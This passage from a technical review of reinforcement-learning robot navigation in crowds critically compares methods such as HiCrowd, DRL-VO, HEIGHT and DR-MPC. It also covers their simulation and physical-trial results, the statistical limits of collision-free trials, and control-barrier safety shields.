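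Zhang and colleagues claim in their abstract a lead of more than 60 percentage points over learned methods. That holds for SARL and DS-RNN, but the lead over LSTM-RL is 11.6 points with 21 people and smaller in most other crowds. SARL and DS-RNN also failed in more than half of the runs with 11 people, which was within their training range, so they had not learned the task properly. Zhang and colleagues trained all the learned methods with PPO, although SARL is originally a value-based method.

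They also blame diluted attention weights. That explanation does not fit DS-RNN's original design, whose weights become more concentrated in larger crowds.

Tests with parts of PSS-Social removed are more informative. The table again shows safe success in per cent.

| Version | 15 people | 17 people | 19 people | 21 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 94.8 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 86.4 |
| Shaping without η | 93.2 | 91.6 | 90.8 | 80.4 |
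| No shaping | 95.6 | 92.6 | 88.0 | 79.6 |
| No cap on the list | 94.8 | 25.4 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| List not sorted | 27.0 | 24.4 | 19.2 | 14.8 |

Without the cap, the success rate collapses once the crowd exceeds 16 people, as the normalisation example suggests. With up to 15 people, the results are identical with and without the cap, probably because the cap was 16 and both versions received the same input. If so, in a crowd of 21 the full method would omit only the five farthest people from its list.

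The shaping matters less. With 17 people it adds 1.4 points, less than the variation between random seeds, although the paper calls the gain significant from 17 people upwards. With 21 people it adds 6.8 points, nearly all due to η.

The test is also a smaller step beyond training than it sounds. A crowd of 21 is 31 per cent denser than a crowd of 16, but the average spacing falls by only about 13 per cent, from 0.75 to 0.65 m. The cap solves a problem with the number of inputs, and the policy then has to cope with the closer spacing.

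### How realistic is such a crowd?

Zhang and colleagues say that a rule moves their pedestrians, but they do not name the rule, give the size of the bodies or state whether pedestrians react to the robot. With a radius of 0.3 m each, 21 people and a robot would cover 69 per cent of the floor, so the simulated bodies were probably smaller. The pedestrians probably also make way for the robot, since ORCA reached its goal safely in 95.2 per cent of runs with 11 people in such a small space.

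The trips are also short. Two random points in a 3 m square are about 1.6 m apart on average, so a typical run is probably only a few steps of walking. If a robot made ten such trips in a row among 21 people, with the same chance of success each time, it would complete all ten without contact only 23 per cent of the time.

The usual pedestrian models may not hold at these densities. *DenseCAvoid* (2020) notes that constant-velocity and constant-acceleration models are inaccurate for people in dense crowds, and that researchers have used the social force model to track people in crowds of low to medium density. People in a tight crowd shorten their steps, turn their shoulders and brush against each other, and a model that treats each person as a disc sliding in any direction leaves out all of this.

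Contact may also need a different treatment. *Learning Contact-based Navigation in Crowds* argues that contact is unavoidable in very dense crowds, so a robot that stops whenever a collision is imminent could not move at all. Stopping can also cause harm, because people may trip over the robot. A safe success rate counts a brush against a sleeve and a hard impact as the same failure. PSS-Social was not tested on a physical robot, so the results show that its inputs and reward work in this simulator but don't establish that a robot could cross a real crowd of that density.

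### Joining people who are going the same way

People in a busy hall often get through by walking behind others. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HiCrowd*, taught a robot to do the same. Their system has two levels:

1. A policy trained by reinforcement learning picks a follow point, a place near the robot that it should head for next.
2. A model predictive controller plans a short path towards this point. It assumes that everyone keeps their current velocity, and balances closeness to the point against closeness to people. The robot carries out the first command, and the controller plans again. After ten such commands, the policy picks a new point.

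The policy earns rewards for reaching the goal, for progress and for moving with a group. To calculate the group reward, the program puts people in the same group if they are close together and have similar headings and speeds. It then scores the robot's fit with each group and pays the highest score:

score = exp(−(Δv/0.5)²) · exp(−(Δθ/15°)²) · exp(−d²)

Here Δv and Δθ are the differences in speed (in m/s) and heading between the robot and the group's average, and d is the distance in metres from the robot to the group's nearest member. A robot 1 m behind a group, with a difference of 0.1 m/s in speed and 5 degrees in heading, scores 0.32. If the headings differ by 30 degrees instead, the score is below 0.01, so the robot gains almost nothing from people who cross its path.

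The score keeps rising as the robot gets closer, and the policy's reward has no penalty for collisions, so only the controller keeps the robot away from people. The group reward is also not potential-based, so in principle the robot could collect extra reward by following a group past its goal. Judging by the travel times, this probably did not happen.

Zhu and colleagues tested HiCrowd in 500 episodes based on recordings of real pedestrians and 500 with two artificial streams of people walking in opposite directions. The simulated people either reacted to the robot according to ORCA or replayed their original paths. Success and collision rates are in per cent.

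| Method | Recordings, people react: success | Time | Recordings, replayed: success | Collisions | Time | Artificial streams, replayed: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiCrowd | 100 | 19.1 s | 88 | 12 | 21.8 s | 99 |
| Controller alone | 98 | 28.3 s | 76 | 9 | 40.7 s | 91 |
| CrowdNav++ | 100 | 26.5 s | 55 | 44 | 26.8 s | 85 |
| ORCA | 77 | 43.4 s | 61 | 26 | 40.8 s | 75 |
| SARL | 78 | 33.3 s | 24 | 71 | 29.7 s | 45 |

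The fairest comparison is with the controller alone, which heads straight for the goal. In the replayed recordings, adding the follow point eliminated the controller's timeouts, which had ended 15 per cent of runs, and almost halved the travel time, but collisions rose slightly, from 9 to 12 per cent. CrowdNav++ is harder to compare because Zhu and colleagues used an existing model, trained for a robot that can move in any direction, and converted its commands.

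Without the group reward, the policy learned more slowly but eventually did about as well. The robot can apparently learn to follow people without this reward, which mainly saves training time.

These experiments test the structure of a crowd more than its density. The robot can join a flow of people only if some of them are moving in its direction. The recorded scenes average 7.3 people and the artificial ones 19.8, but the paper does not give the number per square metre.

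### Twenty trips through a museum

Zhu and colleagues then ran the policy, without retraining it, in a science museum during a holiday. The robot made 20 crossings of a wide area with few fixed obstacles, often with about ten people around it. It moved with, against and across the flow of visitors, and the researchers saw no collisions or freezing.

The robot drove autonomously only while a supervisor held its handle, which had a touch sensor. Zhu and colleagues say they would not have received permission for the experiment without it. The controller treated the robot and supervisor as one disc with a radius of 0.5 m.

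Visitors therefore met a person walking with a robot, and some may have made way for the person. Letting go of the handle would also have stopped the robot, and the paper does not report how often this happened. A laser scanner also guarded against collisions. The trials show that the two levels work together on a real robot among visitors who had no part in the experiment, but not how the robot would perform on its own. Twenty trips is also a small sample. A robot that failed on average once in ten trips would still complete 20 without a failure about 12 per cent of the time.

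### Groups that a robot should not split

HiCrowd rewards the robot for moving with a group, but does not penalise it for driving through one. Katyal, Gao and colleagues (2020) used such a penalty in *Learning a Group-Aware Policy for Robot Navigation*. They cite a study in which up to 70 per cent of pedestrians in a commercial area walked in groups.

An extension of the social force model in CrowdNav makes members of a group attract one another, keep a small distance apart and turn to keep the group's centre in view. Members also start near one another and have similar goals. The simulator stores each person's group membership, so groups don't have to be detected during training. After training, the policy receives only individual positions and velocities, and has to infer from these which people to go around.

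The penalty uses the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all members of a group. For two people it is the line between them. The robot loses 0.25 at every step in which its centre is within 0.6 m of this shape. Suppose two people stand 1.5 m apart and the robot is 0.5 m from the midpoint between them. It is 0.9 m from each person, which is too far for the individual comfort penalty, but the group penalty applies. With steps of 0.25 s, a robot crossing between them at 1 m/s would lose about 1.2, more than the reward of 1 for arriving.

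The table compares the policy with SARL over 250 runs per setting. A run can include several group crossings.

| Crowd | SARL, groups crossed | Group-aware, groups crossed | SARL, time | Group-aware, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people, 1 group | 143 | 15 | 8.24 s | 8.92 s |
| 5 people, 2.5 groups on average | 151 | 22 | 8.23 s | 8.81 s |
| 10 people, 1 group | 176 | 29 | 8.59 s | 9.87 s |
| 10 people, 4.9 groups on average | 258 | 20 | 8.72 s | 10.21 s |

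The robot cut through far fewer groups and took 0.6 to 1.5 s longer because it went around them. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 56 to 40 over 1,000 runs, a difference that could be due to chance. The new policy also used a different training algorithm and other rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the group penalty. But the penalty is the most likely cause of the drop in crossings, since SARL's reward doesn't discourage the robot from passing between two people.

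Katyal and colleagues acknowledge that a robot cannot always respect groups, for example in a narrow corridor. With their weights, a robot might do better to wait than to pass through a group that fills the corridor.

Other researchers represent groups explicitly. Lu, Faragasso and colleagues give the network a separate part for interactions between groups and the robot, because a robot that ignores groups can get stuck or behave rudely. *Group-based Motion Prediction for Navigation in Crowded Environments* (2022) predicts the movement of whole groups and does not use reinforcement learning.

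### The same crowd, rearranged into groups

*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* tests the effect of grouping more directly. Its policies were trained among 20 separate pedestrians in a 12 m square, then tested among 20 who walked in tight groups, at the same overall density.

| Method | Success, separate people | Success, groups |
|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 67.8% | 49.4% |
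| CrowdNav++ | 86.1% | 81.8% |
| New network, no uncertainty estimates | 92.7% | 71.1% |
| New network, estimates as input | 94.1% | 83.1% |
| Estimates as input and a limit on intrusions | 96.9% | 94.1% |

The version without uncertainty estimates lost more than 21 points from grouping alone. The result for CrowdNav++ is less certain than it looks, because its success rate among groups had a standard deviation of 15 points between training runs.

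The full method keeps a running estimate of how wrong its predictions are for each person. The estimate grows when the actual error exceeds it and shrinks otherwise. Training limits how far the robot may intrude into the areas these estimates mark out. The robot therefore gives people in a group more room when their movements don't match the predictions.

That room makes the trip longer. The average path grew from 24.3 m among separate people to 29.7 m among groups, although the square's diagonal is only 17 m. The exact lengths are doubtful, since covering them in the published times would require average speeds above the robot's stated limit of 1 m/s. But the robot probably avoided many groups by driving around the whole crowd, as some robots in Li and Garcke's tests did.

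## Trials among real pedestrians

Simulated crowds leave out the errors of real sensors, the delays of real motors and the choices of real people. Physical trials include all three, but most papers describe theirs too briefly for readers to judge the results. In *DRL-VO*, Xie and Dames (2023) give more detail than most, describing where the robot drove, how far and how fast, and how passers-by reacted.

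### A reward for steering clear early

DRL-VO receives three grids of 80 × 80 numbers and a point to steer for, so its input is the same size whether there are 5 people or 55. Two grids cover the 20 m square in front of the robot, with cells 25 cm wide. A camera-based detector finds people, a tracker estimates their velocities, and the program writes each velocity into the cell where that person is. The third grid holds the last half second of laser scans. The program divides each of ten scans into 80 sectors, keeps the smallest and the average distance in each, and stacks four copies of the resulting 20 rows to fill the grid. The steering point lies 2 m ahead on a planned route.

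Most of the reward is conventional: 20 for arriving, −20 for a collision or for running out of time, 3.2 per metre of progress, and small penalties for fast turns and for coming within 1.2 m of an obstacle. The new term is

r_d = 0.6 · (π/6 − |θ_d|)

where θ_d is the angle, in radians, between the robot's current heading and a desired one. The program finds the desired heading as follows.

1. It draws a number of random headings.
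2. For each heading and each tracked person, it calculates the robot's velocity relative to that person, assuming the robot keeps its speed.
3. It rejects the heading if this relative velocity would lead to a collision. Such velocities form a cone around the line from the robot to the person.
4. It picks the remaining heading closest to the steering point. If none remains, it sets θ_d to 90 degrees.

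Suppose the robot drives straight ahead at 0.5 m/s and a person 3 m away walks towards it at 1 m/s. If both have a radius of 0.3 m, the cone extends 11.5 degrees to either side. The robot has to turn by about 35 degrees to leave it, because most of the closing speed comes from the person. The term is about −0.05 per step until the robot turns and 0.31 afterwards, which equals the reward for 10 cm of progress. If the person were walking away at 1 m/s instead, the term would be 0.31 from the start, even if the robot drove straight on. A penalty based only on distance would be the same in both cases.

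A robot also receives this reward for standing still in front of a clear path, so the potential-based guarantee discussed earlier does not cover the reward. The trained policy did not exploit this by standing still. In simulation, about 90 per cent of its speed commands were near the maximum.

In a simulated copy of a university lobby, the DRL-VO policy reached 94 per cent of its goals without a collision when there were 5 pedestrians and 79 per cent when there were 55. Without the heading term, the figures were 84 and 60 per cent. Its advantage over other methods did not hold in every layout. In an open square with 35 pedestrians, it succeeded in 87 per cent of cases, while an older policy that stops and waits succeeded in 96 per cent.

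### Students who kept their distance

Xie and Dames ran the policy on a TurtleBot at Temple University during the rush between classes, without further training. The robot made three runs in an indoor hallway, one in the lobby reproduced in the simulator, and one outdoors. The runs covered 65 goals and 574 m, which took about 23 minutes at the reported speeds. Xie and Dames report no collisions. The average speed was between 0.37 and 0.43 m/s in every run, although crowd density varied.

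They also noticed that people often stopped to watch the robot, and that most who noticed it kept well away from it. Their simulated pedestrians had also kept well away, because the social force model they followed had an added repulsion from the robot that was stronger than the repulsion between two people.

The trial therefore supports the simulator's assumption more than it tests how the policy performs when that assumption fails. The training had not included people who stop to watch the robot, but someone standing still is easier to avoid than someone walking into its path. A person who hasn't noticed the robot is a harder case, and Zhu and colleagues point out that people may overlook a small robot and react too late. Xie and Dames do not count such encounters, and they did not run another controller in the same places. Students who passed the robot every day might also start to make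 less room for it.

DRL-VO's heading reward is an advantage here. It is calculated as if people will keep their current velocity, so the robot is trained to take full responsibility for avoiding them, even though the simulated pedestrians also helped. Researchers could test whether this is enough by running the trained policy with the added repulsion switched off.

### People who block the way

*Structured Graph Network for Constrained Robot Crowd Navigation with Low Fidelity Simulation* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2024) came from the group that had developed DS-RNN. In its simulation, 80 per cent of the ORCA pedestrians ignored the robot, so that it would not learn to force everyone to yield. The other 20 per cent reacted to it, to keep some resemblance to a real crowd.

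Their robot uses a detector for people and a map for everything else. It uses the map and its own position to calculate what a laser scanner would measure if nobody were there. People cannot block this artificial scan, and the simulator does not have to imitate furniture in detail. Three attention modules weigh how people affect one another, how obstacles affect people and how people affect the robot. A recurrent layer adds memory.

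In 500 simulated tests with two to four people and seven to nine obstacles, the policy succeeded in 75 per cent of runs, collided in 15 per cent and ran out of time in 10 per cent. A policy given one raw scan containing both people and obstacles succeeded in 58 per cent.

Liu and colleagues then ran the policy on a TurtleBot 2i in a university building, among 11 fixed obstacles. People walked along predefined routes, and one to three others stood still. The robot reached its goals without a collision whether or not the walkers reacted to it, but it failed when people deliberately blocked its path. Liu and colleagues call the policy overfitted to the simulated pedestrians, which never deliberately blocked the robot.

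ORCA pedestrians get in the robot's way only while heading somewhere else, so its training never included a person who steps in front of it each time it changes direction. The paper mentions only that the robot failed, not what it did, so the seriousness of the failure is unclear. Stopping would be acceptable, since no policy can get past someone determined to block a narrow passage, but driving into the person would not. Such people do exist outside experiments, since curious passers-by also blocked the robot in the trials by Fan and colleagues.

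It also gives no number of physical trials, so we can't tell whether the robot did better in the building than in the simulator.

### Perception, dynamics and behaviour

A policy may do worse on a robot than in simulation because of differences in what the robot perceives, how it moves or how people behave. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2024) adjusted their simulator for all three in *HEIGHT*, a later system from the same group with a similar network and the same kind of artificial scan.

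Perception errors include missing a person, misjudging a velocity and mistaking an object for a person. HEIGHT's simulator adds random noise to positions and copies the limits of the real camera, which has a 120-degree field of view and detects people between 1 and 15 m away. On the physical robot, the policy doesn't use people's velocities because they are hard to estimate.

*NavG* runs actual detectors during training. The simulator alternates between pedestrians' true positions, those positions with added noise, and the output of a laser-based or a camera-based detector. Both detectors process simulated sensor data, so their mistakes may differ from those they would make in a real corridor. The policy also receives laser distances, which help it correct some of these mistakes. In one test, the detector mistook objects beside a narrow gap for people, but the robot still drove through the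 gap. In another, the detector missed a pedestrian close to a wall, but the robot still left room for the pedestrian.

The researchers compared NavG with DRL-VO and STC-TEB, an optimisation-based planner, in 200 simulated runs among moving pedestrians, 100 with each detector.

| Method | Success | Average time | Passed behind the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| NavG | 96% | 26.6 s | 74% |
| NavG without guidance points | 80% | 28.0 s | 54% |
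| DRL-VO | 78% | 28.2 s | 42% |
| STC-TEB | 72% | 26.3 s | 56% |

Guidance points mark the middle of gaps between obstacles, including the gaps in front of and behind a pedestrian. Without them, NavG did about as well as DRL-VO, so most of its lead seems to come from them. The comparison does not show how much training with detectors helped, because it includes no version trained only on true positions. NavG also had the advantage of training in the scenarios used for the comparison, and the paper does not mention retraining DRL-VO there. In the hardware demonstrations, the robot swerved when one pedestrian suddenly stepped aside into its path, and it stopped and tried to reverse when another deliberately stopped. These were single encounters, with no success rate reported.

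Robot dynamics are easier to measure than pedestrian behavior, because an engineer can command a speed in an empty room and record how long the robot takes to reach it. Liu and colleagues measured such delays and built them into HEIGHT's simulator. In tests by Brito and colleagues, training GA3C-CADRL with realistic acceleration limits cut its collisions by more than half.

Human behaviour is the hardest to copy, because it depends on what the robot does. In HEIGHT's simulation benchmark, again 80 per cent of pedestrians ignored the robot. Before testing the robot in public, Liu and colleagues retrained the policy with pedestrians who all reacted to the robot and kept farther away from it, because they consider real people cautious around robots. Simulated people froze if they were about to hit the robot from outside its view. The robot then drove through an atrium with 14 to 25 people and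 an outdoor area with more than 35, where it joined the people walking in its direction. As with DRL-VO, the training assumed that people would help avoid collisions. The paper gives no counts for these drives.

Partial tests could show whether a policy fails because of the robot's dynamics, its perception or the way people behave. *Learning When to Adapt* put virtual pedestrians around a physical robot, which tests the robot's dynamics without detection errors or unexpected human behaviour. If a policy passes that test but fails with real people, the cause must be perception or human behaviour. Researchers could then give the robot people's exact positions from a motion-capture system. If it still fails, the cause is probably human behaviour.

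### Rankings that change on the robot

A simulator can underestimate every policy's collision rate and still be useful if the best policy in simulation is also the best on the robot. Liu and colleagues tested this on a small scale by running HEIGHT, DRL-VO and a standard planner 30 times each in two indoor spaces. People walked along fixed paths so each method faced the same encounters. The first two numeric columns give success rates in simulation, and the others give counts from physical trials.

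| Method | Simulation, 5–9 people | Simulation, 0–4 people | Hallway, successes in 18 | Lounge, successes in 12 | Collisions in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEIGHT | 88% | 97% | 18 | 10 | 2 |
| DRL-VO | 59% | 82% | 9 | 8 | 13 |
| Standard planner | 16% | 29% | 13 | 10 | 3 |

HEIGHT came first in both settings. DRL-VO led the planner by 53 percentage points in the less crowded simulation but fell behind it on the robot, with 17 successes to the planner's 23 in 30 trials each. Chance could explain the planner's lead on the robot, but it is much less likely to have hidden a DRL-VO lead as large as the one in simulation.

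The simulated and physical tests differed in several ways. In simulation, the planner used only its short-range part, the dynamic window approach, while the physical robot also had a route planner. DRL-VO needs people's velocities, and the robot's estimates of these were noisy. Liu and colleagues also think DRL-VO's large grids made it hard to train in narrow spaces. They tested a version of DRL-VO they had retrained themselves, so its 13 collisions do not contradict the collision-free runs at Temple University.

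The collision counts include collisions with furniture. HEIGHT failed twice, both times because someone had moved tables and chairs after the robot's map was made, so the artificial scan was out of date.

DRL-VO's rank also changed in a 2022 navigation contest with only static obstacles, where it came first in simulation and third on a physical robot. The simulated courses were fields of cylinders and the physical ones were mazes with a single sensible route, so the drop may be due to the different courses as well as the move to a physical robot.

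Studies of robot navigation without crowds have measured this problem more systematically. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) compares nine navigation models in a laboratory and in a scanned copy of it. At first, the correlation between success in the copy and in the real room was only 0.18 (1 would be perfect). Tuning the simulator's settings raised it to 0.844. In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (2022), policies that used an image-recognition model trained on real pictures did worse in simulation than their rivals but better in a real home. The paper's explanation is that design choices made to improve simulated results can easily overfit to the simulator.

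A scan can reproduce a room, but not how the people in it will respond to each policy. Applying the same method to crowds would require testing several policies among real pedestrians, with enough encounters per policy to rank them.

### Asking people how it felt

Success rates also don't measure how a pass feels to the person. Simulated tests usually use distance as a proxy, such as the 0.5 m limit of Zhou and colleagues. In *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) instead had 32 volunteers walk past an oncoming robot in a hallway 3.2 m wide and rate each of the 477 passes from 1 to 5.

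None of the controllers was a learned policy. One used a social force model, and another used a version of that model that reacts to the time left before a collision, calculated as distance divided by closing speed. In the remaining passes, an operator steered the robot by remote control at a fixed 1.4 or 2.8 m/s, although the participants believed it was driving itself.

| Controller | Average smallest distance | Median comfort | Median smoothness |
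|---|---|---|---|
| Social force | 0.73 m | 3 | 4 |
| Social force with time to collision | 0.99 m | 4 | 4 |
| Operator, 1.4 m/s | 0.95 m | 4 | 5 |
| Operator, 2.8 m/s | 1.02 m | 4 | 5 |

Distance mattered, since the controller that passed closest to people got the lowest comfort rating, but it does not fully explain the ratings. The second controller and the slower operator kept almost the same distance from people, yet people rated the operator higher for comfort overall, although the medians were equal. The operator also drove faster than the controller and left less time before a possible collision, so neither speed nor time explains the preference. Jafari and colleagues suggest smoothness as the reason, but say they do not know what makes a movement seem smooth.

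A comfort penalty based only on distance would not capture this. Participants in the FAPL study also disliked SARL's sudden stops. The hallway volunteers were about 26 years old on average and already trusted robots, so other people might be less forgiving.

Jafari and colleagues also cite a similar experiment in which a policy trained on a wide range of simulated pedestrian behaviour succeeded in 91 per cent of trials, compared with 73 per cent for ORCA. Their own two controllers succeeded in every pass, but the experiments used different speeds, so the results do not show that a social force model is safer than a learned policy.

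### What a run without collisions can prove

Most trials among real pedestrians include too few encounters to estimate a low collision rate. If a robot collides in a share p of encounters, and the encounters are independent, its chance of completing n encounters without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n (the rule of three). A robot that completes 100 encounters without a collision could therefore still have a collision rate of about 3 per cent, which would mean about six collisions a day if it had 200 encounters a day.

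The table applies the exact formula to trials without a collision. The units differ because few researchers count encounters.

| Trial | Completed without a collision | Collision rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| HEIGHT, hallway | 18 trials | up to 15% per trial |
| HiCrowd, museum | 20 crossings | up to 14% per crossing |
| DRL-VO, campus | 65 goals | up to 4.5% per goal |
| SA-CADRL, university building | at least 70 people nearby | up to 4.2% per person |
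| Jafari and colleagues, hallway | 320 autonomous passes | up to 0.9% per pass |

Even these limits may be too optimistic, because the 320 passes were not independent. They came from 32 people who each met the autonomous robot ten times. If each person behaved the same way every time, the trial would provide only as much evidence as 32 independent encounters, and a collision rate of about 9 per cent would be plausible. The limits also apply only to people who behave like those in the trial, and passes in which the pedestrian prevented a collision count as successes for the robot.

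Larger trials are feasible. Showing that a robot collides in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters takes about 3,000 encounters without a collision. In the SA-CADRL trial, about ten people came near the vehicle each minute, so a robot in a similarly busy building would need roughly five hours. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 490 hours, which is a lot for a research group but not for a company with several robots.

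Comparing the collision rates of two policies takes more data than setting a limit on the rate of one. Researchers would need about 2,300 encounters with each policy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between collision rates of 1 and 2 per cent. Emergency stops and close passes are more common than collisions, so counting them can reveal a difference sooner. Recording how far each person moved aside also helps show how much of the avoiding the robot did.

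## Safety shields and controllers that combine learning with planning

Most trials among real people are too small to show that a learned policy rarely collides, so some designers limit what the policy can do. A safety shield checks the policy's actions and changes only those that would break a safety condition. A residual controller uses a network to correct a conventional planner's command. In a hierarchy, the policy picks an intermediate goal or a driving mode, and a planner or a simpler rule does the driving. Shen and colleagues note a growing number of such hybrids.

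### How a shield limits the closing speed

Many shields use a control barrier function, a number h that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. For one person, a simple choice is

h = d² − D²

where d is the distance between the centres of robot and person, and D is the smallest distance the designer allows. The shield accepts an action only if

dh/dt ≥ −α · h

where the gain α sets how quickly h may fall. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never gets there as long as the condition holds.

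Suppose d is 2 m, α is 1 per second, and D is 0.8 m (two radii of 0.3 m and a comfort distance of 0.2 m). Then h is 4 − 0.64, or 3.36. Because h changes 2d times as fast as d, the distance may shrink at no more than 3.36/4, or 0.84 m/s. The robot may drive at that speed towards someone standing still. But if the person approaches at 1 m/s, a robot that can only move along the line between them has to back away at 0.16 m/s or faster.

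| Distance | Highest closing speed | Robot's motion if the person approaches at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1.39 m/s | may approach at up to 0.39 m/s |
| 2 m | 0.84 m/s | must retreat at 0.16 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 0.54 m/s | must retreat at 0.46 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.18 m/s | must retreat at 0.82 m/s |

In open space, the robot can also move sideways, because the condition limits only the speed along the line. Once the robot has left the person's path, the closing speed drops and it can drive forward again.

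Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, give a formula for the smallest change that makes a velocity v acceptable. If a · v is below b, the filter replaces v with

v + (b − a · v) · a / ‖a‖²

Here a is the direction in which h grows fastest, and b is the lowest value of a · v that satisfies the condition. In the example, if the policy outputs a velocity of 0.5 m/s towards the approaching person and 0.3 m/s sideways, the filter changes the approach to a retreat at 0.16 m/s and leaves the sideways motion unchanged.

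### What the guarantee assumes about the person

The shield assumes that people keep their current velocity. If the person in the example was about to stop, the retreat was unnecessary. The same assumption can also make the shield underestimate the risk. If the robot is driving at 0.84 m/s towards someone standing 2 m away, and that person starts walking towards it at 1 m/s, the closing speed jumps to more than twice the limit.

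The robot must also be able to retreat fast enough. With a top reverse speed of 0.5 m/s, it can no longer satisfy the condition by backing away once a person approaching at 1 m/s is within 1.44 m. If the designer instead assumed that anyone might walk straight at the robot at 1 m/s at any moment, the robot could not come within 2.28 m of anyone and would freeze in most corridors.

With several people, the conditions can contradict each other. If one person approaches from the front and another from behind, both 2 m away and walking at 1 m/s, the robot would have to back away from both at once. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DODGER*, trained a robot among up to 20 moving obstacles. Their program found an action that satisfied every condition in 99.6 per cent of its calculations and had to relax the conditions in the rest. At 50 calculations a second, it relaxed them about once every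 five seconds on average, though probably more often when the robot had the least room.

*Can I join you?* (2026) uses a barrier filter on humanoid robots that join a group. It describes the filter as a safety intervention and does not claim that it guarantees that the robots avoid collisions. The program recalculates at fixed intervals, and between calculations it treats the one robot it does not control as stationary at its last position. A shield also depends on perception, so if it uses the same list of tracked people as the policy, it cannot protect someone who is missing from that list.

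### Training with the filter switched on

A filter can also run during training, which prevents most collisions while the policy learns. Yang and colleagues tested whether a policy trained this way comes to rely on the filter. Their simulated robot crossed a square with stationary obstacles in 1,000 random layouts. The safety reward in the table penalizes the policy for breaking the barrier condition and for proposing velocities that the filter has to change.

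| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, no filter | not reported | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

A policy trained with only the filter relies on it. With the filter off, the policy did worse than one trained without a filter. In training, the filter made dangerous velocities harmless, so the policy had little reason to avoid them.

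The safety reward largely solves this. One of its terms is exp(−c²/0.25) − 1, where c is the size of the correction. In the example above, the filter changes the velocity by 0.66 m/s, so this term is −0.82, close to its minimum of −1. DRL-VO's heading term also turns a geometric check into a reward.

Training with both the filter and the safety reward, rather than the reward alone, gained only 0.8 points when the filter was off in the test, which could be due to chance. The gain was 4.1 points when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's motion. The experiment had no moving obstacles, so it cannot show how either policy would cope with people.

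Park and colleagues object to running the filter during training because the policy then never encounters the situations its own actions would lead to. DODGER executes the policy's actions unchanged in simulation and uses the filter's output only to calculate penalties. With obstacles moving at up to 0.6 m/s, it reached a 95 per cent success rate after about 114 million steps. A version that ran the filter during training needed 277 million, and another had not reached that rate after 600 million.

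They also compared several barrier functions. The robot's turning commands were close to their maximum for 87 per cent of the time with a barrier based on d² − D², and for 5 per cent of the time with one that uses relative velocity. When the robot drives straight at someone, turning does not immediately change how fast the distance shrinks, so the d² − D² barrier does not indicate which way to turn.

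The finished policy runs without a filter. In a demonstration, a humanoid robot walked among five pedestrians and reached its goal without a collision, although the barrier value dropped below zero three times. In one case, a pedestrian walked faster than any obstacle in training. In the other two, the detector had trouble separating two people and reported movement when they were almost standing still. A filter would probably have steered the robot away from those two people unnecessarily. Park and colleagues describe only this run in detail, and one run is little evidence of how often the policy would collide.

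### DR-MPC: mixing a planner's command with a learned one

An ordinary residual controller adds the network's output to the planner's command. If the planner asks for 1 m/s and the network for −0.4 m/s, the robot drives at 0.6 m/s. Han, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *DR-MPC* (deep residual model predictive control), mix the two commands instead:

1. A model predictive controller calculates the speed and turning rate that would best follow a given path through a virtual corridor. It ignores people.
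2. An attention network adapted from CrowdNav++ reads people's recent positions and proposes six commands for avoiding them, one for each combination of two speed ranges and three turning ranges.
3. Further layers pick one of the six and give it a weight w between 0 and 1.
4. The robot carries out w times the avoidance command plus (1 − w) times the path command.

Suppose the path command is 1 m/s straight ahead and the avoidance command is 0.2 m/s with a turn of 0.8 rad/s. With a weight of 0.25 on the avoidance command, the robot drives at 0.8 m/s and turns at 0.2 rad/s. With a weight of 0.75, it drives at 0.4 m/s and turns at 0.6 rad/s. A mixture of two safe commands can be unsafe, for example if half a swerve steers the robot into the person, so the network has to learn the weight as well.

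At the start of training, the program subtracts about 0.66 from each weight and sets negative results to zero. No weight can then exceed 0.34, so the untrained robot mostly follows its path. The amount subtracted is learned and shrinks during training. An ordinary residual controller at first follows the planner only on average, because its random corrections still push the robot off course.

A separate safety component handles unfamiliar situations. It compares the network's internal description of the current situation with stored descriptions. If the hundredth-closest match differs too much, it treats the situation as unfamiliar and projects the motion of the robot and pedestrians 2 s ahead, assuming that the robot follows its command and the pedestrians keep their current velocities. If the robot would come too close to someone, a fallback rule picks the safe command closest to the path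 command.

Nothing checks the policy in familiar situations. Han and colleagues chose settings so that more than 95 per cent of situations in simulation counted as familiar by the end of training. The safety component therefore protects the robot mainly during training and cannot guarantee its safety afterwards.

### Four hours of practice among people

Han and colleagues first trained several controllers in simulation for 37,500 steps each, about 2.5 hours of driving, with six ORCA pedestrians who could see the robot. DR-MPC succeeded in 57 per cent of runs without its safety component and 58 per cent with it, compared with 20 per cent for an ordinary learned policy and 21 per cent for an ordinary residual controller. These results show that DR-MPC learns quickly, but not that it would still be ahead after longer training. DS-RNN, for instance, was trained for more than 250 times as many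 steps.

DR-MPC came too close to someone in about 30 per cent of runs with or without the safety component. The component helped early in training and made the final policy faster, at 1.17 s per metre instead of 1.32 s.

The shield's decisions got worse as the policy improved. Early on, 21 per cent of the commands it rejected would have caused a collision at the next step, but by the end only 5 per cent would have. Some of the others might have caused a collision later. When the fallback rule caused a collision, the policy's own command would also have done so in 90 per cent of cases at first, but in only 3 per cent at the end. The projection assumes that people keep their velocity, but ORCA pedestrians make way, so it misjudges close encounters.

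The researchers then trained DR-MPC from scratch on a wheeled robot, with up to four people around it. This took 3.75 hours of driving, spread over about 15 hours because of pauses for updates and charging.

The reward falls by 5.6 for each m/s that a person's speed changes between steps, and by 3.5 for each radian the person turns. On the physical robot, this penalty reflects how real people react, which no simulator can reproduce. But the robot also loses reward when someone slows down for reasons unrelated to it.

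In the final test, each controller drove six loops past people who were standing, walking or crossing in a group. Under the fallback rule in the first row, the robot follows the path unless the 2 s projection shows a problem.

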